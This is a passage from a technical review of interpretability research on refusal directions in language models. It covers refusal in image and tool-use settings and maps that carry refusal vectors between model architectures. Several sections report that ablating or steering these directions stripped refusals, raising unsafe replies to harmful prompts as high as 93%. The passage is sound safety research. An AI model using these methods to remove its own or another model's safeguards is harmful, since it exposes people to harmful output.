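The correction makes the biggest difference in Molmo2 and InternVL, where the uncorrected direction barely distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones. In the two Qwen models, it reduces over-refusal but also lowers refusal of unsafe images by 15 to 19 points, so the offset was a smaller problem there. Some of these differences may come from changes in steering strength, because the method sets that strength by the activation's distance from the text averages, and the correction changes that distance.

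One average also can't remove every effect of an image. With the corrected method, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on MMMU, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The choice of layer still mattered, since applying the method at every layer instead of one reduced refusal of unsafe images to below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2.

Adding the same text directions increased refusal of harmful requests about videos from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. Both multimodal studies only tested adding directions, so they don't show that ordinary refusals of these inputs depend on the text direction.

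### Refusing to act

The strongest case for additional directions comes from tool use, in which a model sends commands to other software, for example to delete a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful tasks, both as chat requests and to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools. Part of the drop appeared even when the tools were only visible and the models were told to answer in prose.

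The researchers mainly compared harmfulness directions, because most of the models refused nearly every harmful chat request, which left too few answered ones to compute a refusal direction. In the deepest layer they examined, the chat and tool-use directions had cosines of 0.22 to 0.71. Sampling noise can't explain cosines this low, since estimates from separate halves of the same data had cosines of at least 0.94. Each direction still detected harm in the other setting, where a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one 73% to 94% of the time.

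The chat direction can differ this much from the tool-use direction and still detect harmful requests in tool use. At a cosine of 0.5, projecting onto the chat direction captures half the length of the shift that harmful requests cause with tools, but ablating that direction leaves 87% of the length. Detecting harm in both settings therefore doesn't show that one direction controls refusal in both.

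Rodríguez and colleagues could compare refusal directions directly in only two models, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They divided each cosine similarity by the agreement between two estimates from the same setting, so that 1 would mean no difference beyond noise. The result fell from 0.66 to 0.40 across the layers of Ministral and from 0.54 to 0.25 across those of Llama, so how different the two kinds of refusal appear depends on the layer. Near the output, the model is preparing to write either prose or a command, and this difference in format may account for some of the gap.

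A higher threshold for refusing could explain much of the drop in refusal with tools, without a new direction. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests at the same position along a common harmfulness direction, the models refused less often with tools, especially when the requests were less harmful. A wrong zero point doesn't explain this, because in seven of the models the tool version of a request usually lay lower along the direction than the chat version. Correcting for that offset would widen the gap between the thresholds.

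They also found that those seven models use partly different neurons to represent harm in chat and in tool use. But different neurons can write to the same direction, so this doesn't establish a second dimension of refusal. To do that, researchers would have to show that ablating two directions stops refusals in both settings but ablating any single direction doesn't.

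## Do refusal representations transfer between models?

The refusal directions for chat and tool requests come from the same model, so researchers can compare them entry by entry. This doesn't work for separately trained models, because the same entry of an activation can represent unrelated things in each. Researchers first have to translate one model's activations into the other's space. They have transferred single refusal vectors this way, sometimes with large effects. However, a translation can be flexible enough to transfer a single vector successfully even if the models have little in common.

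### Why copying a vector usually fails

A refusal direction from one model may not work in another, even if both models give the same replies. Suppose a model refuses when the first coordinate of its activations exceeds 1. If we swap the first two coordinates in every weight that reads or writes them, the new model gives the same replies but refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 1. Ablating (1, 0) stops refusal in the original but not in the copy. Training starts from random weights, so two models can differ by a swap like this or by a more general rotation. Their activations may also have different lengths. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per activation and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a vector from one can't be added to an activation of the other. Base and chat versions of a model are an exception, because chat training starts from the base model's weights.

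Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried copying a vector directly. A masked diffusion model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several steps, whereas an ordinary chat model writes one token after another. They adapted Arditi and colleagues' method, ablating the best difference-in-means direction at every layer, token and step. One direction was enough to control refusal in several diffusion models. Effective directions also came from template tokens before the request, because attention in these models runs both ways, so early tokens can draw on later ones.

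The refusal direction from the diffusion model LLaDA 8B controlled refusal in that model but did not reliably do so in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary chat model. Shnaidman and colleagues infer that representations of safety depend on the architecture. But a direction copied between two ordinary transformers would probably have failed too if they had started from different random weights.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found that a refusal direction copied from one model to another without translation had a cosine of 0.01 with the second model's own refusal direction, no more than chance would give. Ablating the copied direction therefore leaves more than 99.99% of the second model's refusal direction in place. This would happen even if the second model were an exact replica of the first in rotated coordinates, so a failed copy is almost no evidence about what two models share.

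### Translating activations with a matrix

An alignment map carries activations from a source model to a target model. To fit one, researchers run both models on the same prompts and store the activations as the columns of two matrices, X_s and X_t. The simplest method looks for a matrix W that makes WX_s close to X_t. It usually includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries:

minimise ‖WX_s − X_t‖² + λ‖W‖².

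The solution is

W = X_t X_sᵀ (X_s X_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

If each model's activation were a single number, and one prompt gave 2 in the source and 6 in the target, W would be 12 / (4 + λ), which is 3 without a penalty (λ = 0) and 2 with λ = 2. Once fitted, W maps a refusal direction r in the source to Wr in the target.

The trouble is that W has so many entries. If both models have activations of length 4,096, it has about 16.8 million. Four hundred prompts supply only 1.6 million target values to fit them to. Many different matrices will then reproduce the target activations exactly, provided that no source activation is a combination of the others. Let μ and ν be the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Any of these matrices gives

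W(μ_s − ν_s) = Wμ_s − Wν_s = μ_t − ν_t,

so it sends the source's difference in means to the target's. This would hold even if the target activations were random numbers. A free matrix can therefore construct the target's own refusal direction from the prompts used to fit it, whether or not the models represent refusal alike. The ridge penalty makes the match approximate but doesn't remove the problem.

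A ridge map can also send unrelated vectors close to the target's refusal direction. The formula for W begins with X_t, so every vector that W produces is a combination of the target's activations on the fitting prompts. If those prompts include both harmful and harmless ones, the difference between the two groups is likely to dominate the output. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, random source directions sent through a ridge map had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, so a high cosine after such a map is poor evidence of a shared representation.

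The orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted. It allows only matrices R with RᵀR = I, which rotate or reflect a space without stretching it. Because R leaves lengths unchanged,

‖RX_s − X_t‖² = ‖X_s‖² + ‖X_t‖² − 2 tr(RᵀX_tX_sᵀ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. If X_tX_sᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best choice is

R = UVᵀ.

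This map sends each right singular vector, a direction in the source space, to the corresponding left singular vector, a direction in the target space. When the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the same formula gives a partial rotation, which preserves lengths and angles only in as many dimensions as the smaller space has.

A rotation at width 4,096 has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as the free matrix. More importantly, a rotation can't change the angle between two directions. Suppose two directions are 60° apart in the source model and their counterparts are 90° apart in the target. A free matrix can map both directions exactly onto their counterparts, while the best rotation misses each by 15°.

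*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* argues that a rotation cannot synthesise a direction. Rotations preserve angles, so this is true of a pair of directions at the wrong angle, but some rotation maps any single unit vector to any other. If the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is the strongest pattern common to both sets of activations, the first singular vectors will be close to the two refusal directions, and the rotation R will map one to the other even if the models share nothing else.

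### A rotation from transformers to other architectures

The same paper tested rotations between models that move information between tokens differently. Its main target, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. RWKV-6 is another recurrent model, and Zamba2 7B combines a state-space design with attention. The researchers fitted a rotation on activations from harmful and harmless prompts, used it to map a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B into each target, and ablated the mapped direction. As a control, they applied the same rotation to a random direction and made the result perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts whose replies a judge model classed as unsafe.

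| Target, and where the direction was read | Source | No ablation | Carried direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

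In Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction works as well as the model's own direction, which raised the figure to 41.5%. In RWKV-6, the random direction produces more than half of the effect, so much of the result there may come from disturbing the model. The researchers don't consider the result at Zamba2's attention output decisive. They also discard a result from the reverse transfer, in which Falcon-Mamba's vector was carried into Mistral by rotation. The judge rated 92.5% of the replies unsafe, but only 3.0% were coherent.

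With a ridge map, transfer worked both ways in all three pairs of models tested. Ablating Falcon-Mamba's direction in Llama raised unsafe replies from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for Llama's own direction and 8.0% for a random one. In the cases where a transferred direction beat the model's own, at least 77% of the replies passed a coherence check. Llama's own difference in means may therefore not have been the best direction available, as Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient searches also suggested. Adding a transferred direction to Falcon-Mamba cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 97.0% to 28.5% with Llama's direction and to 29.5% with Mistral's, while adding a random direction didn't reduce it.

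The directions came from the output of a layer's attention or recurrent component, before the model adds it to the residual stream. In a separate comparison on Falcon-Mamba, adding a direction estimated from this component output lowered jailbreak success to 6%, whether the researchers added it to the component output or to the residual stream. With a direction estimated in the residual stream, the measured rate stayed at 100%, mostly because the model produced repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. In Mistral, the direction from the component output gave a rate of 15% when added to that output and 23% when added to the residual stream, while the direction from the residual stream gave 48%. A transfer can therefore fail because of where the researchers estimated the direction, even with a good map between the models.

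### How much does the rotation prove?

After the rotation, the direction from Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. Ablating one is therefore practically the same as ablating the other, so the ablation adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarity. A rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could produce that similarity just by matching each group of prompts across the two models.

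The researchers got this cosine only after rescaling every dimension of both models to the same variance. Without rescaling, the directions carried over from Llama and Mistral had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35, respectively, with the target's own direction, and ablating them had almost no effect. The complete map therefore stretches the axes as well as rotating them, which weakens the claim that the two spaces differ only by a rotation.

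In one control, they fit the rotation on mismatched pairs, where the source and target activations came from different prompts. They then used this map to transfer a probe for harm and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.33, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the correct pairing clearly matters. But if the mismatching pairs some harmful prompts with harmless ones, it also destroys the contrast between the groups. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group. If the transferred probe still worked, the map would need only the harmful and harmless labels, not any finer resemblance between the models.

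Another test left out one category of XSTest prompts at a time, fitted the map and the probes on the remaining seven, and scored the category left out. Across categories, the carried probe's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. On discrimination, the hardest category, the two scored 0.75 and 0.78. Two probes that are nearly the same vector will succeed and fail on the same prompts, so a map that had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own axis could also produce this match. The researchers argue that it could not, because such a map would contain no information about which categories are hard for Falcon-Mamba.

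Their test with very few labels is better evidence. They gave two methods the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba. One method used the prompts to compute a difference-in-means direction. The other used them to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, then transferred a direction computed from plentiful labels in Llama. On a category of harm absent from the fitting data, the transferred direction had the higher AUROC at every number of labels, by 0.032 to 0.046. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the other method.

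A map that only matched the two groups in those few prompts could at best reproduce the target's own difference in means. The improvement therefore suggests that Llama's direction contained information about other kinds of harm and that this information remained useful in Falcon-Mamba. The advantage disappeared on familiar kinds of harm, where both methods were close to perfect.

This result concerns detecting harm, which may be most of what the map transfers. Codestral-Mamba 7B, a state-space model for writing code, rarely refuses harmful requests. A probe on its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the resulting direction never produced coherent refusals. Models can evidently represent harm similarly even if only some of them connect it to refusal.

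### Maps fitted on ordinary text

Matching the two groups is less of a concern if the map comes from text unrelated to refusal. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that such maps exist between models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. In their account, each model's activations are a projection of a large feature space that the models share. An affine map takes the first model's activations back to the shared space, then projects them into the second model. If the first model is smaller, its projection may have lost information that the map can't recover.

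Bello and colleagues support this account with features from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each autoencoder's dictionary is a matrix with 16,384 rows, one per feature. They predicted the 2B matrix from the 9B matrix by least squares and report a total error of about 114, which they call small because it is spread over millions of entries. But whether 114 is small depends on the scale of those entries. Dictionary features usually have length 1, which would make the total length of the 2B matrix √16,384 = 128. An error of 114 would then leave 79% of the squared length unexplained. Predicting a random matrix of the same scale from the 9B matrix's 3,584 columns would leave about 78%, so on that assumption the fit is no better than chance. A likely reason is that the two autoencoders list their features in different orders. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for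 random matrices, but those matrices may have had larger entries.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it tests behaviour. It used an affine map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, fitted on general text, or in one version on a mix that was one-third real chat conversations. For base models, the fit used ten million tokens, more than 4,000 for each dimension of the smaller model. With that much data, the map can't match arbitrary targets as it could with a few hundred prompts. A refusal vector was computed in the 2B model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, carried into the 9B model and added at various strengths to make the model comply. The reported effect was the same as with the 9B model's own vector. On multiple-choice tests of other behaviours, the carried and native vectors also had closely correlated effects in most tasks.

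For refusal, each point is an average over only 15 replies, so at a true rate of 50% the standard error is 13 percentage points. The experiment could easily miss a moderate difference between the two vectors. GPT-4.1 rated whether each reply was harmless, which doesn't distinguish a refusal from a useless answer. There is a smaller problem in the formula for carrying a vector v, which Bello and colleagues write as Av + p, where A is the matrix and p the constant of the affine map. A steering vector is a difference between activations, and the constant cancels:

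(Ax + p) − (Ay + p) = A(x − y).

Including p adds the same offset to every carried vector, whatever behaviour it is meant to change.

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) had less success with simple maps. According to Bello and colleagues, whose work was concurrent, it got mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder. It also fitted its maps on the data that supplied the steering vectors, so its successes are open to the objection about constructed directions.

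### Drawing on many layers at once

Most maps between two models' activations link one layer of each model, usually at a similar relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead use a weighted mixture of all source layers for each target layer. A small network computes the weights separately for each prompt and then translates the mixture into the target's space. They fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models, using about a thousand everyday instructions and no refusal data.

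To check a map, the researchers translated a prompt's activations and found the nearest real activations in the target model. These belonged to the same prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the relative depths of the two models, compared with 69% to 76% for maps that pair layers by relative depth. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept only the most important source layer for each target layer, so no single layer of one model seems to correspond exactly to a layer of another.

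For refusal, they translated the target model's activations into a second model's space, applied the second model's refusal vector there, and translated the change back. They then applied this change at every layer of the target model. The table summarises the percentage of harmful AdvBench prompts each model answered when steered with vectors from each of the other six.

| Steered model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
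|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 90.5 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.3 | 84.1 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 80.3 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.9 | 66.0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.3 | 51.0 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 | 30.4 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2 | 26.2 | 13 |

Transfer can work well between model families. The vector from Qwen2.5 7B raised compliance to 90.5% in the smallest Llama model but only to 33.9% in the smallest Qwen model. Within both families the effect is smaller in larger models, and Gemma is hard to steer with any vector. These differences may reflect how robust each model's refusals are as much as how similar the models are.

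Sudakov and colleagues report that their method beats the alternatives by a wide margin on average. On AdvBench, the results for individual pairs average 43% for their method and 31% for pairing by relative depth, but 45% for a plain network that takes all the activations at once, which they leave out of the main comparison. Their method came first in 10 of the 42 pairs. Evidently, better translation of activations in general doesn't guarantee better transfer of refusal.

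Some of the successes are also hard to interpret as transfers of refusal. The researchers tried both adding and subtracting each vector and kept whichever produced more compliance on a separate set of prompts. In six pairs, adding the refusal vector produced more compliance, although it should have made the model refuse more. Compliance reached 34% to 40% in three of those pairs. All six vectors came from the two smaller Qwen models, so they may have worked mainly by disturbing the steered model. Sending a random vector through the same maps would show how often this happens.

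The method's map is nonlinear and depends on the prompt, so it turns one fixed vector in the second model into a different change for each token and layer of the first. Because these changes also vary from prompt to prompt, they can span many dimensions. So even a perfect result would not show whether one direction is enough to control refusal in the steered model.

### Carrying a subspace instead of a vector

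Transferring one vector tests whether a single direction in the source model maps to the right direction in the target. A subspace can transfer even if the models divide it into directions differently. Suppose that after translation the source's main refusal direction is (1, 0, 0) and the target's is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, and ablating the first leaves 80% of the second's length. But if both models use the plane of the first two axes for refusal, the planes match, and ablating the translated plane removes the target's direction completely.

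The subspace, however, doesn't specify which direction inside it is the main one, or which way along that direction leads to refusal. Addition requires this information, though ablation doesn't. A refusal cone excludes negative weights, so transferring one would also require its basis vectors with their signs.

Principal angles measure how well two subspaces agree. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of B_c and B_t are perpendicular unit vectors that span the carried and target subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of B_tᵀB_c. For instance, let the carried plane be spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the target plane by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

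B_tᵀB_c = [1, 0; 0, 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The principal angles are 0° and about 53°. The planes share one direction fully and the other only in part, which a single overlap score would hide. With a ridge map, the right baseline is a random subspace sent through the same map, since the map pulls unrelated vectors towards the target's refusal direction.

Rotating one model's refusal representation onto another's is a stricter test for a subspace than for a single direction, because the rotation has to preserve the angles between several directions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives a rough illustration of how this could fail. It measures the persona direction, which is the shift that a role-play jailbreak adds to a harmful request. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions is −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba (about 107°), 0.08 at Llama's attention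 output (85°), and 0.52 in Llama's residual stream (59°). The best rotation of Llama's two directions onto Falcon-Mamba's would miss each by 11° using the attention output and by 24° using the residual stream. Whether two models seem to share a pair of directions therefore depends partly on where researchers read them.

Suppressing a second direction, which represents a persona rather than refusal, made strengthening refusal more effective against role-play jailbreaks on Falcon-Mamba. Strengthening refusal alone lowered the jailbreaks' success rate from 81.5% to 38.0%, suppressing the persona alone lowered it to 79.5%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. The combination didn't work the same way in RWKV-6 or Zamba2, and the researchers conclude that it has to be calibrated for each model, whereas the refusal direction carries over.

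### Low-rank alignment and the missing comparison

One way to carry a subspace is to align only the main directions of each model. Let the columns of U_s and U_t be the k directions along which the source's and target's activations vary most. The map is

W = U_t Q U_sᵀ,

where U_sᵀ reduces a source activation to k numbers, Q translates those numbers, and U_t turns them into a target activation. With k = 50, Q has 2,500 entries instead of 16.8 million, so a few hundred prompts can determine it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which Sudakov and colleagues cite among methods for transferring steering, uses linear subspace alignment of this general kind to transfer capabilities.

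A low-rank map discards whatever lies outside the chosen directions. If a refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the map keeps only the first axis, it keeps 36% of the direction's squared length. The smaller directions of a refusal subspace are the most likely to be lost, because they may have low variance. Losing them could make it look as if models share only the main direction.

None of the transfer experiments above compares transferring a refusal subspace with transferring a single vector. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B would suit this test, because in both models ablating Winninger's five kernel directions increased harmful replies much more than ablating one. Researchers would fit a rotation and several low-rank maps on ordinary text, without harmful prompts, so that the maps couldn't simply match the harmful and harmless groups. They would transfer one direction and then all five from Qwen2.5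 to Qwen3, ablate them there, and compare the results with ablating Qwen3's own one and five directions. Random subspaces sent through the same maps would serve as controls.

If the models share the whole subspace, five carried directions should outperform one by nearly as much as five native directions do, and all five principal angles should be small. If they share only the main direction, the first angle should be small and the others large, and the four extra carried directions should add no more than random ones. In that case, the extra directions might depend on each model's training data or on the prompts used to find them, even if both models need some extra directions to refuse. Repeating the test with the models swapped would help to distinguish a real difference between them from a poor map.
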